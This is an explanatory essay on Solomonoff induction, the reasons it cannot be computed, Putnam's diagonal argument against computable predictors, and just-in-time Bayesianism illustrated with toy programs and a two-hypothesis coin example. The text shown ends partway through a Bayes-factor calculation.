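# Just-in-time Bayesianism and computable approximations of Solomonoff induction

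## Ideal Bayesian induction and why it cannot be run

Just-in-time Bayesianism is a way of reasoning under uncertainty with limited computing power. A reasoner starts with a small set of hypotheses, updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive, and looks for new hypotheses only when the current ones predict badly. After finding a new hypothesis, the reasoner redoes the past updates with it included. In textbook Bayesian inference, by contrast, every hypothesis has a probability before the first observation, and none is added later. Solomonoff induction takes the textbook approach to its limit by averaging over all computer programs to make predictions, giving more weight to shorter programs. It has very strong guarantees, but no computer can carry it out. Every method that a computer can run falls short of this ideal somewhere, and we need the ideal's exact definition to see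 where.

### Predicting with a mixture

In the usual setting, bits arrive one at a time, and after each bit a predictor gives a probability that the next one will be 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that one can recast any inductive inference problem in this form, including classification and regression.

A hypothesis here is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next bit, given the bits so far. One hypothesis is that the bits alternate, starting with 0, which makes every probability 0 or 1. Another is that each bit is 1 with probability 0.7, whatever came before. Multiplying the probabilities a hypothesis gives to the successive bits of a string $x$ gives its probability for the whole string, written $\mu(x)$. The 0.7 rule gives the string 1101 the probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.10.

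Each hypothesis $\mu_i$ starts with a prior probability $w_i$, its weight before any data. Once the string $x$ has arrived, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$w_i(x)=\frac{w_i\,\mu_i(x)}{\sum_j w_j\,\mu_j(x)}$$

The sum in the denominator is the Bayesian mixture, $\xi(x)$, which is the probability of $x$ under all the hypotheses, each weighted by its prior. The probability that a 1 follows $x$ is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$. This equals the average of the hypotheses' predictions for the next bit, weighted by their current posteriors, so the reasoner can predict well without choosing a single hypothesis.

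Bayes' rule does not specify which hypotheses to include or what priors to give them. If the set omits the true hypothesis, updating cannot add it. But Rathmanner and Hutter point out that because the priors must sum to one, each added hypothesis leaves less probability for the others. They generally advise using the smallest set that contains the truth. Solomonoff induction addresses the case where we don't know which set that is, by including every program and assigning each a prior based on its length.

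### Programs, complexity and the Solomonoff prior

A universal machine takes a description of any other machine, followed by that machine's input, and produces the output that machine would have produced. The kind suited to sequence prediction is called a monotone machine. It reads its program from left to right and writes output bits as it goes. It can never erase a bit it has written, and it may go on writing forever.

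With a universal machine $U$ fixed, one can measure how complicated a string is. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

$$K(x)=\min\{\,|p| : U(p)=x\,\}$$

Rathmanner and Hutter compare two strings of a thousand digits. One consists entirely of 9s and has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The other is random and has about as much complexity as a string of that length can have, because any program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole string.

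The Solomonoff prior extends this from the single shortest program to all of them. For a string $x$,

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

The sum runs over the minimal programs whose output begins with $x$, whatever they print afterwards. A program is minimal if no shorter beginning of it already yields $x$. If we feed the machine bits from a fair coin, the chance of tossing a particular program of $n$ bits is $2^{-n}$, so $M(x)$ is the chance that the machine's output begins with $x$. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* contrasts this with treating every history of the world as equally likely, which would make the past no guide to the future. Solomonoff instead assumes that coin tosses choose the code that generates the history, and code produces regularities.

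A string $x$ with a short program has a high $M(x)$, because its shortest program is one term in the sum. Longer programs also add to the sum, so $M(x)$ is higher when many different programs produce $x$. The sum also includes random sources. One program copies all further input straight to the output, and when the input is coin tosses, this behaves exactly like the hypothesis "each bit is a fair coin toss". Other programs turn the tosses into biased coins or more complex random processes.

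Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed taking priors from the lengths of inputs to a universal machine. This was one of four models of induction in the paper, and he said in the abstract that he had few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, gave the exact form of this universal prior in 1970 and 1971. Its construction is the central result of the second chapter of his January 1971 dissertation, available in English as Levin (2010), *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*.

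### Four programs

A toy case shows the machinery at work. Suppose that only four programs exist.

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Output | Posterior after 010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat 0 | 2 bits | 1/4 = 16/64 | 000000… | 0 |
| repeat 01 | 3 bits | 1/8 = 8/64 | 010101… | 8/11 |
| repeat 0100 | 5 bits | 1/32 = 2/64 | 010001… | 2/11 |
| print 010, then 1s | 6 bits | 1/64 | 010111… | 1/11 |

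The data begin 0, 1, 0. "Repeat 0" fails at the second bit, so its weight drops to zero even though it was the shortest program. The other three fit, and their weights sum to 11/64, which is $M(010)$. "Repeat 01" and "print 010, then 1s" both continue with a 1, so $M(0101)$ is 9/64. The next bit is therefore 1 with probability 9/11, about 0.82. The remaining 2/11 is the probability of a 0, which "repeat 0100" predicts.

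Updating here means deleting the programs that mispredicted a bit and rescaling the weights of the rest. The three remaining programs keep their initial proportions of 8 to 2 to 1 because each predicted the data perfectly. Until the fourth bit arrives, "repeat 01" is favored only because it is shorter.

### What the mixture guarantees

These predictions can be scored by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/8 gives three bits, and certainty gives zero loss if it was right and infinite loss if it was wrong. Because probabilities multiply along a sequence, their logarithms add, so a predictor's total log loss on a string $x$ is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to $x$ as a whole. A predictor's regret against a rival is its total log loss minus the rival's.

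For a Bayesian mixture and any member $\mu_i$ of it, two lines bound the regret on every string whatsoever. The proof is in Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, among other places:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_j w_j\,\mu_j(x)\;\ge\; w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

$$-\log_2\xi(x)+\log_2\mu_i(x)=-\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{\mu_i(x)}\;\le\;-\log_2 w_i$$

The first line holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. The second substitutes this bound into the definition of regret. A program of $n$ bits has a starting weight of $2^{-n}$, so the mixture's regret relative to that program is at most $n$ bits, however long the sequence is.

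For "repeat 01" the limit is 3 bits. Suppose the data are 010101… and continue that way. The mixture gives the second bit a probability of 11/27, a loss of 1.30 bits. The loss is 0.29 bits on the fourth bit (probability 9/11) and 0.17 bits on the fifth (8/9). After that only one program is left, and there is no further loss. The total is about 1.75 bits, which is below the limit because the four starting weights add up to 27/64 rather than 1, so "repeat 01" starts with a weight of 8/27 after rescaling.

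If some member predicts the actual sequence without error, the mixture's predictions converge to the truth. That member's loss is zero, so the mixture's total loss over all time is at most $-\log_2 w_i$. An infinite series of non-negative numbers can have a finite sum only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the probability given to the correct next bit tends to 1. Each time the mixture gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit, so if the error-free member is a 3-bit program, this can happen at most three times. The bound does not limit when these mistakes happen. A sequence can look like "repeat 01" for a million steps and then change, if a program for the change exists and is long enough to have been outweighed until then.

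For random sources, Rathmanner and Hutter measure the squared Hellinger distance (which compares square roots of probabilities) between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones at each step. The expected sum of these distances over all time is at most $\ln(1/w_i)$. With probability one, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

The regret bound holds even if no hypothesis in the set is true, but convergence requires a true one. Sterkenburg notes that having a member that converges on a given sequence is not enough to guarantee that the mixture converges on it too. A member can approach certainty so slowly that its total loss grows without limit, and a mixture whose total loss stays within a few bits of that member's may still predict wrongly again and again.

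If the data begin 0, 1, 1, all four toy programs fail, because each predicts a 0 in third place. The mixture therefore gave the observed 1 a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite and Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero. The regret bound does not help, because the programs it compares the mixture with have also lost an infinite amount. This cannot happen with the full Solomonoff prior, because for every finite string there is at least one program that contains the string and prints it.

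### How much depends on the machine

Program lengths depend on the universal machine, and so do $K$ and $M$. The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which Levin credits to Kolmogorov and, independently and in slightly different terms, to Solomonoff. If an interpreter of $c$ bits lets machine A run every program written for machine B, then each of those programs works on A with $c$ extra bits. Complexities on A therefore exceed those on B by at most $c$, and the regret bound worsens by at most $c$.

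How useful this guarantee is depends on how much data there is. A predictor that always assigns probability one half loses exactly one bit per binary observation, so on a sequence of a thousand bits, a guarantee of staying within two thousand bits of the best program is useless. The constant can also be arbitrarily large. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string there is some universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They consider such machines pathological, since a designer would have to know the string beforehand and build it in. They propose using only "natural" machines that can interpret one another with short programs, but admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". Sterkenburg takes the problem more seriously because the theory's guarantees hold for all universal machines and so give no reason to prefer one, yet two machines can make very different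 predictions on a given stretch of data.

He has a related doubt about simplicity. Rathmanner and Hutter present the prior as combining two old maxims, Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the data and Ockham's to favour the simplest. But the two-line proof uses only the fact that each weight is positive, so a prior that gave some very long programs more weight than short ones would satisfy the same theorem with different constants. The theorem therefore gives a reason to include every program, but much less reason to give short programs more weight.

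### Why nobody can run it

$M(x)$ is difficult to compute because we cannot always tell which programs belong in the sum. That depends on what each program prints, and some programs stop printing but keep running forever, so running them may never settle the question. The sum also includes infinitely many programs, but this alone need not prevent us from computing it. We can calculate an infinite sum to any accuracy if we can work out each term and know how fast the remainder shrinks.

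No general test can pick these programs out. This is the halting problem, and the argument goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a test could correctly determine, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop. One could then write a program D that takes the text of a program, applies the test to that program running on its own text, and loops forever if the answer is "stops" but stops if the answer is "never stops". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the test answers. The answer is therefore wrong in either case, so no such test exists.

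The toy case shows how this spoils prediction. Suppose a fifth program, 4 bits long, prints 010, then searches through the whole numbers and prints 1s if the search ever succeeds. Its weight is 4/64, so adding it raises $M(010)$ to 15/64. The probability that the next bit is 1 is 13/15, or 0.87, if the search succeeds, and 9/15, or 0.60, if it goes on forever. Running the program for longer can reveal that the search succeeds, but no run, however long, can establish that it never will. A method that covers all programs has to handle every search that can be written as a program.

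When the search never ends, the probability of a 1 is 9/15 and the probability of a 0 is 2/15, which leaves 4/15 on neither. In general, $M(x0)+M(x1)$ is smaller than $M(x)$ because, as *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* explains, some programs print $x$ and then nothing more. $M$ is therefore a "semimeasure", a probability assignment in which some of the probability may be missing.

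Admitting only programs that always go on to print another bit would not make the mixture computable either, because no test can pick out those programs. Solomonoff's 1964 paper already contains a mixture over well-behaved hypotheses alone, and Sterkenburg reports that Solomonoff noted there that it is not computable.

A computer can approximate $M(x)$ from below. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two for another step, then the first three, and so on, so that every program eventually runs for as long as necessary. When a program prints output that begins with $x$, the computer adds that program's weight to a running total. The total never decreases and converges to $M(x)$, but the computer can never determine how much is still to be added.

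A prediction is even harder to compute, because it is a ratio of two such totals and can move in either direction. Suppose that "repeat 01" and "repeat 0100" are the first programs counted. The estimated probability of a 1 after 010 is then 8/10. When "print 010, then 1s" is counted, the estimate rises to 9/11. It falls to 9/15 when the search program prints its 010, and if the search later succeeds, it jumps to 13/15. Mathematicians call a quantity like this limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm's guesses eventually settle on the right answer, but there is no way to tell when they have. If a quantity is computable, an algorithm can give the answer and stop.

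Kolmogorov complexity has the same defect. Any program that prints a string puts an upper bound on the string's complexity, but a shorter program that is still running may eventually print the same string. Levin wrote that in practice one has to be content with computable upper bounds, and he cited other mathematicians' results showing that every such bound is very coarse in some cases. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that no algorithm can find the best regret bound either, because complexity is not computable.

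Making actual predictions requires cutting the sum down to something finite, which loses the guarantee of learning every computable pattern, since no computable predictor can have that guarantee. There are two broad approaches. The just-in-time approach works with few hypotheses and adds more when needed. The other does the work in advance, for instance by choosing a restricted family of hypotheses over which an exact sum is feasible, or by training a neural network to imitate the sum before the real data come in. In the toy case, a just-in-time reasoner sees 011, finds that all four programs have failed and starts looking for a fifth. A reasoner that did the work in advance would have considered many more than four programs before the first bit arrived.

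## What a predictor that can be run has to give up

No computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to build a formal logic of induction. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, Putnam set two conditions that no inductive method can meet together: it should eventually detect any pattern a computer could generate, and a computer should be able to carry it out.

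### Putnam's diagonal argument

Take any computable predictor $p$. We can build a sequence against it one bit at a time. At each step we run $p$ on the bits so far and look at its probabilities for 0 and for 1. They cannot both be greater than one half, so we choose a bit to which $p$ gave one half or less:

$$x_{t+1}=b\quad\text{where}\quad p(b\mid x_1\ldots x_t)\le\tfrac12$$

In a tie we choose 0. Since $p$ is computable, this diagonal sequence is computable too, by a program that consists of $p$'s program and a few extra lines to pick the bit. That program predicts the sequence without error. But $p$ never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step, and its regret after $t$ observations is at least $t$ bits. If $p$ were learning the pattern, that probability would approach 1.

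Laplace's rule of succession is a simple case. After $n$ bits of which $k$ were 1s, it gives the next 1 a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. At the start, 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the tie makes the first bit 0. The rule then gives a 1 the probability 1/3, so the second bit is 1, which produces another tie. The pattern repeats, so the diagonal sequence is 010101…, the output of the three-bit program "repeat 01" from the toy case. After ten bits, the total loss is 11.4 bits for Laplace's rule and zero for "repeat 01".

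A mixture with half its weight on Laplace's rule and half on "repeat 01" soon learns to expect the alternation, but it is also computable, so it has a diagonal sequence of its own. The mixture gives a 0 the probability 3/4 at the first step, so the new sequence starts with a 1. That eliminates "repeat 01" and leaves only Laplace's rule to defeat, which gives 10010101…. Adding this sequence to the mixture would produce yet another diagonal sequence. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that each such sequence takes about as long to compute as the predictor it defeats, and that systematically adding them makes a mixture far slower without eliminating the problem. Only a mixture over all computable predictors would eliminate it, and that mixture is not computable.

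No single computable sequence defeats every predictor, because for each one there is a simple predictor that gets it right. The diagonal sequence has to be built to defeat a particular predictor, so it is unlikely to appear in natural data such as rainfall records. But an opponent with a copy of the predictor and enough time to run it can produce the sequence.

The same construction gives a second proof that Solomonoff's prior $M$ is not computable. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) assume that $M$ is computable and build the sequence against it. $M$ then gives the first $t$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-t}$, which shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. But because $M$ is assumed to be computable, some program prints the sequence, and the probability can never fall below that program's weight, which is a fixed positive number.

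Carnap and Putnam wanted to give probabilities to hypotheses in a language rich enough for science, not just to sequences of bits, and there the conflict is worse. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine languages that include arithmetic. They start from a framework that the logicians Gaifman and Snir proposed in 1982, which gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no algorithm can compute them either. A formula that defined them would also define the true sentences of arithmetic, as those with probability 1, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula can do this. Mercier and colleagues then try a weaker framework that relies on what the axioms prove rather than on what is true. It allows probabilities that a formula can define, but they are still not computable.

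### How far Solomonoff's prior escapes

A similar problem arises for functions on whole numbers, and its solution explains the form of Solomonoff's prior. Suppose a program could list exactly the programs that take a number and always return a number. Then the function that runs the $n$-th program on input $n$ and adds one would also be computable and always return a number. But it differs from the $n$-th program at input $n$, for every $n$, so no program on the list computes it. Therefore no program can produce such a list. This is called a diagonal argument because it changes the diagonal entries of a table with programs as rows and inputs as columns. If we also allow programs that never return an answer on some inputs, we can list them all. The contradiction disappears because the $n$-th program may return no number on input $n$ to add one to.

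Levin's version of Solomonoff's theory does the same with hypotheses. It admits every hypothesis whose probabilities for strings a computer can approximate from below, even if the probabilities of all strings of a given length sum to less than one. A program can list all of these hypotheses, and their mixture, $M$, belongs to the same class. Its regret against each member is bounded by a constant for that member. Computable hypotheses have no such mixture, because the mixture over all of them is not computable.

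An algorithm can approximate the Solomonoff probabilities of whole strings from below, but not the predictions, which are ratios of those probabilities. Leike and Hutter proved the negative result, and Sterkenburg later found a shorter proof.

Suppose some algorithm could approximate $M$'s next-bit probabilities from below, with estimates that only rise. Whenever $M$ gave the next bit a probability above one half, we would eventually find out, because the estimates would cross one half. Now we feed $M$ a string of 1s. The sequence 111… is computable, and on every computable sequence $M$'s probability for the correct next bit converges to 1, so at some point its probability for another 1 exceeds one half. When the algorithm confirms this, we add a 0 instead and then go back to 1s. The sequence with a 0 at that point and 1s ever after is also computable, so the probability of a 1 must exceed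 one half again, and when the algorithm confirms it we add another 0. Repeating this gives a computable sequence on which $M$ infinitely often gives the actual next bit a probability below one half. This contradicts $M$'s convergence on computable sequences, so the algorithm cannot exist.

Leike and Hutter also classified two variants of $M$ that deal with the missing probability. Solomonoff's normalization rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 at each step so that they add to 1. The other leaves out every program that stops printing after finitely many bits.

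| Predictor | Probability of a string | Probability of the next bit | Learns every computable pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any computable predictor | computable | computable | no |
| $M$ | approximable from below | limit-computable | yes |
| $M$, normalized | limit-computable | limit-computable | yes |
| $M$ without programs that stop printing | not limit-computable (on some machines) | not limit-computable (on some machines) | yes |

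They argue that any ideal model should at least be limit-computable, because an ordinary computer cannot even approach anything beyond that level. A limit-computable quantity has what they call an anytime algorithm, which gives its current guess whenever we stop it.

Sterkenburg doubts that this makes $M$ usable. Someone has to decide when to stop the algorithm and issue a prediction. If the decision follows a computable rule, the rule and the algorithm together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, a computer cannot carry out the method. Widening the class again to admit every limit-computable predictor doesn't help. Those predictors become computable given an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, so Putnam's original construction works against them too.

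### An anytime mixture with no missing probability

A mixture of genuine probability measures (hypotheses whose probabilities for 0 and 1 always add up to 1) may be within reach of anytime algorithms, although the last row of the table might suggest otherwise. This variant is difficult because no test can pick out the programs that print forever. A recent construction, which has not been peer reviewed, avoids the need for such a test by repairing faulty programs instead of excluding them.

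The algorithm treats every program as if it were meant to take a string and a precision and return the string's probability to that precision. At stage $t$, the algorithm runs the program on a fixed series of these inputs, with $t$ steps for each. Each answer confines one string's probability to an interval, and the algorithm accepts the answer only if some probability measure fits all the intervals so far. If the program runs out of steps or gives an inconsistent answer, the algorithm tries no more inputs. It then chooses a measure that fits the accepted intervals, putting as much probability as possible on the strings that come first in alphabetical order.

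If the program calculates a computable measure, the algorithm accepts more and more of its answers as $t$ grows, and the chosen measures converge to that measure. If the program is faulty, the algorithm accepts only finitely many answers, so its choice eventually stops changing. The limit is a computable measure in both cases. Giving the repaired programs weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on produces a mixture that contains every computable measure and whose probabilities sum to 1.

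The search program from the toy case prints 010 and adds 1s only if its search succeeds. While the search is running, the repaired version (ignoring rounding) is the hypothesis "010, then 0s", because 0 comes before 1 in alphabetical order. After 010, the mixture then gives 1 a probability of 9/15 and 0 a probability of 6/15, which includes the 4/15 that was missing before. The probabilities now always add up to 1, but the probability of a 1 still jumps to 13/15 if the search succeeds.

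This mixture has a fixed bound on its regret against every computable measure, though not against $M$. Ebtekar and colleagues cite several other limit-computable predictors with such a bound, so $M$ is one ideal among several. Stopping any of these predictors at a fixed stage leaves a computable predictor, which has a diagonal sequence.

### Two replies that do not combine

Critics of Solomonoff induction have long complained that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary. Sterkenburg shows that this choice amounts to choosing a prior, because varying the machine produces the same set of predictors as varying the weights in the mixture, as long as the weights are computable.

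Defenders usually reply that the differences eventually stop mattering. For any two universal priors, each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so neither rules out anything the other allows. If the data come from a computable source, the predictions of both converge with probability one to the true probabilities, and therefore to each other. There are always exceptional sequences on which the two never come to agree. A second common complaint is that nobody can compute such a prior, and the usual reply is that we can approximate it.

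Sterkenburg reports that Sven Neth argued in 2023 that defenders cannot use both replies. The convergence reply requires that neither prior rule out what the other allows. But every computable approximation rules out its own diagonal sequence, because the probability it gives to longer and longer stretches of that sequence shrinks to zero. A second approximation may well allow the sequence, since its own diagonal sequence can be different.

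Laplace's rule and its mixture with "repeat 01" behave this way. Suppose the data are 010101… without end. After ten bits, the mixture gives the next 0 a probability of 0.9998, while Laplace's rule gives it one half. The disagreement grows with more data, because the mixture's probability that the alternation will continue forever tends to 1, while under Laplace's rule it is always zero. These two predictors could be approximations on two different machines, or two ways of restricting the same prior.

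A defender could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same possibilities. They would then converge, but there would be at least one computable sequence that none of them could learn, and Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. Alternatively, she could say that the incomputable prior represents her real beliefs and the approximation only helps her calculate. She would then have to explain how a person or a machine can hold beliefs that no computable process could reproduce, which is difficult if everything they do is computable.

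I do not think the dilemma should worry someone who never expected a universal prior. Two computable mixtures that both contain the true source still converge to it with probability one, so they agree in the limit. They lose the guarantee of agreement for every computable source. A user of either mixture therefore has to ask which hypotheses it contains, which the theory of $M$ does not specify.

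### Is the ideal a gold standard?

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability, his name for the universal prior, could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems" even though nobody can compute it. On this view, we limit program length and running time, compute what we can, and come closer to the ideal as computers improve.

Sterkenburg objects that any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on some machine. For example, a machine could run Laplace's rule if its input starts with a 0, and run other programs only after a prefix of a thousand 1s. This machine is universal because it can run every program, but an approximation that ignores prefixes this long contains only Laplace's rule. So we can't infer how a method will predict from the fact that it approximates Solomonoff induction. Any approximation also loses the one property that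 made the ideal attractive, its ability to learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate amounts to little more than "include as many hypotheses as possible". He would rather researchers think hard about what their methods assume and where those assumptions hold.

The trick works only if we choose the machine after seeing the method. Once the machine is fixed, most methods are not close to its prior, so the advice rules them out. But the theory gives no reason to prefer any one machine. Even on a fixed machine, more computing can make a prediction worse for a while. In the toy case, counting the search program lowered the estimate from 9/11 to 9/15, which is further from the right answer if the search later succeeds.

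Ebtekar and colleagues argue for the other side, but they accept that every learner needs a bias that does not come from the data. Suppose an unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to the same range, and we have seen it map 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible values at 0. We cannot choose a bias just from past experience of which ones work, because extrapolating from that experience is another learning problem of the same kind. They also accept that "prefer the simple" is empty by itself, since any prior is a preference for simplicity in some code.

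They propose favouring what is accessible from the information the learner already has. They give the universal machine a second input, $q$, which holds all of that information, such as the contents of the learner's disks and a snapshot of the web. $M^q(x)$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$ when its program comes from coin tosses and it can look things up in $q$. If a more suitable programming language exists, its interpreter is already in $q$, and a program needs only a short address to use it.

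Their main theorem compares $M^q$ with any rival predictor $\mu_p$, where $p$ is the rival's code. The regret of $M^q$ is

$$\log_2\frac{\mu_p(x)}{M^q(x)}\;\le\;\log_2\frac{M^{p}(x)}{M^q(x)}+c\;\le\;\log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}+c'$$

The first step holds because a universal predictor with access to $p$ can run the rival, so its loss exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. The second holds because a predictor with access to both $p$ and $q$ can ignore $q$, which also adds at most a constant to its loss. Both constants depend only on the machine. The last logarithm is the number of bits of loss that reading $p$ would save a predictor that already has $q$. A rival can therefore beat $M^q$ by a hundred bits only if its code contains roughly a hundred bits of information about the data that are not available from $q$.

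The usual regret bound grows with the full length of the competing predictor's program. This one grows only with the information the program contains about the data $x$, so even an endless random seed in the code adds little if it is unrelated to $x$. A companion theorem shows that a program of $r$ bits, even a randomized one, can generate on average at most about $r$ bits of such information. A short program therefore can't be expected to turn $q$ into a much better predictor.

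This answers the worry about machines better, because what a learner has on its disks is a matter of fact. How $q$ is arranged is still somewhat arbitrary. Two snapshots with the same contents can put different items at short addresses, and the theorem holds for both. The difference may be a few dozen bits, which can decide the prediction with twenty observations but hardly matters with a million.

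The theorem guarantees that no accessible method does much better than $M^q$, but this guarantee fails for every computable approximation of $M^q$ whose code is in $q$. A predictor that prints the approximation's diagonal sequence needs only a few more lines of code, so it is accessible too. $M^q$ has low regret against this predictor, while the approximation's regret against it grows by at least one bit per observation.

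Ebtekar and colleagues concede that every computable predictor can suffer unlimited regret, and they recommend aiming for their bound when the learner has far more computing resources than the rival. This condition rules out the diagonal rival, which has to run the learner to contradict it. A computer can reach this goal with a mixture over all programs up to a given length, each with a fixed time limit per bit. The mixture keeps the ordinary regret bound against every program that meets the limits, but it is slow, since covering programs of up to 30 bits can mean running a billion of them for each prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues expect a learner with limited resources to keep finding new candidate programs indefinitely, and so to build up its bias over time instead of fixing it at the start.

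## Starting with a few hypotheses and noticing when they fail

Nuño Sempere proposed just-in-time Bayesianism in a February 2023 blog post of the same name. He took the name from just-in-time compilation, in which a computer translates a program into machine code while the program runs, instead of translating all of it beforehand. Sempere similarly wanted to avoid starting with every hypothesis. A full set about, say, the war in Ukraine would be more than any person could handle, but too narrow a set may leave out the truth.

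His definition takes one sentence, which we can spell out as a loop:

1. Choose a few hypotheses and their priors.
2. Update on each new observation.
3. Check whether the set still predicts well enough. If it does, go back to step 2.
4. If it does not, search for more hypotheses, give the larger set priors, redo the past updates and go back to step 2.

Sempere says he does not really explain how to find new hypotheses. He also says the problem of priors remains, since Bayes' rule does not determine what probability a new hypothesis should get. He expects that the method could run a version of Solomonoff induction and reach the correct hypothesis about any computable phenomenon in a finite but enormous time. He offers this as an intuition and does not prove it.

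He also leaves open what counts as predicting well enough, and the analogy with compilation doesn't help. A just-in-time compiler produces more machine code when the running program reaches untranslated code. Bayes' rule gives no such signal to a reasoner who lacks the right hypothesis, and without a signal the loop never leaves step 2.

### Two false hypotheses about a coin

Sempere's example is a reasoner with only two hypotheses about a coin. "2/3 tails" gives tails a probability of 2/3 on every toss, and "1/3 tails" gives it 1/3. If both have a prior of one half, each tail doubles the odds in favour of "2/3 tails" and each head halves them. After $T$ tails and $H$ heads, the odds are

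$$\frac{P(\text{2/3 tails}\mid x)}{P(\text{1/3 tails}\mid x)}=2^{\,T-H}$$

Suppose the coin lands tails on every toss, so it may well have tails on both sides. After 13 tosses, the odds are 8,192 to 1 in favor of "2/3 tails", and the reasoner is 99.99% sure of it. But he gives the next tail a probability of only about 2/3, and he will never go higher, because his prediction is a weighted average of 1/3 and 2/3.

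If the tosses split evenly, the odds return to 1 to 1, and the reasoner gives the next tail a probability of one half, which is correct for a fair coin. But he is still undecided between two loaded coins, so he gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 115, when the probability for a fair coin is 1 in 1,024.

A fair coin usually won't leave him undecided either. The gap between heads and tails tends to grow with the square root of the number of tosses, and the odds depend exponentially on that gap. After 100 tosses, there is an 8% chance of an exactly even split and a 48% chance that one of the two hypotheses has a posterior above 99%. Which hypothesis is favoured depends on luck and keeps changing. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, cite a 1966 result by Berk that when several false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior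 can alternate between them forever. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) calls the case of a fair coin and two equally wrong biases the "fair-coin paradox", and connects it to spuriously high posterior probabilities for evolutionary trees.

When one hypothesis is closer to the truth than the others, the posterior concentrates on it. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with the hypothesis instead of the true probabilities. For a coin that lands tails 60% of the time, "2/3 tails" is the closer hypothesis, with a divergence of 0.014 bits per toss. After 30 tails in 50 tosses, the odds favour it by 1,024 to 1. Gelman and Shalizi warn that the closest hypothesis may still be badly wrong about the quantity a scientist cares about.

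*Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* reports a similar result for models of the brain's wiring. When the researchers left out the model that had generated the data, the posterior concentrated on one or two of the remaining models instead of spreading evenly over them. The ranking was still informative, because the models that ended with zero probability were almost all among the furthest from the true one.

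### Why updating raises no alarm

Bayes' rule rescales the posteriors to add up to one, so they would be the same if every hypothesis had given the data a probability a million times smaller. They therefore show which hypothesis predicted best, but not whether it predicted well. Gelman and Shalizi add that the reasoner expects to succeed whatever happens. In Sempere's example, the reasoner is certain before the first toss that the share of tails will approach either 1/3 or 2/3.

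Adding a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the others is true, does not solve the problem by itself. To update its probability, we would need to know how likely it makes the data, but "something else is going on" gives no probability for tails. Gelman and Shalizi argue that even if we could calculate that probability, the catch-all would change the posterior substantially.

The evidence of failure is in the denominator of Bayes' rule, the mixture probability $\xi(x)$, which cancels out of any comparison between hypotheses. For the coin it is

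$$\xi(x)=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac23\right)^{T}\left(\tfrac13\right)^{H}+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac13\right)^{T}\left(\tfrac23\right)^{H}$$

Any particular long sequence is improbable, so a low value of $\xi(x)$ is not enough to show that the hypotheses have failed. The set gives 13 tails in a row a probability of 1 in 389, a log loss of 8.6 bits. It gives any particular sequence of 7 tails and 6 heads a probability of about 1 in 16,600, a loss of 14 bits. A test based on total loss alone would flag the mixed sequence first, although 13 straight tails are much better evidence that both hypotheses are wrong. To detect failure, we need to know how well some other predictor could have done on the same data.

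### Comparing the set with a benchmark

A natural benchmark for the coin is a uniform prior over biases, which treats every probability of tails from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. Its probability for a sequence of $n$ tosses is

$$b(x)=\int_0^1\theta^{T}(1-\theta)^{H}\,d\theta=\frac{T!\,H!}{(n+1)!}$$

The benchmark predicts each next toss using Laplace's rule. The alarm sounds when $b(x)/\xi(x)$ reaches a threshold such as 20, or equivalently when the set's total log loss exceeds the benchmark's by $\log_2 20$, about 4.3 bits. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor, and *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* explains that we can read it as a comparison of accumulated errors in predicting one step ahead.

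If every toss lands tails, the benchmark gives the sequence a probability of $1/(n+1)$, and its lead is

$$\frac{b(x)}{\xi(x)}=\frac{2\cdot 3^{n}}{(n+1)(2^{n}+1)}$$

This ratio is 19.96 after 12 tails and 27.8 after 13, so the 13th tail triggers the alarm. By then, the set's total log loss is 8.6 bits and the benchmark's is 3.8 bits.

An even split takes much longer to detect. With $k$ tails and $k$ heads, the lead is

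$$\frac{b(x)}{\xi(x)}=\frac{(9/2)^{k}}{(2k+1)\binom{2k}{k}}$$

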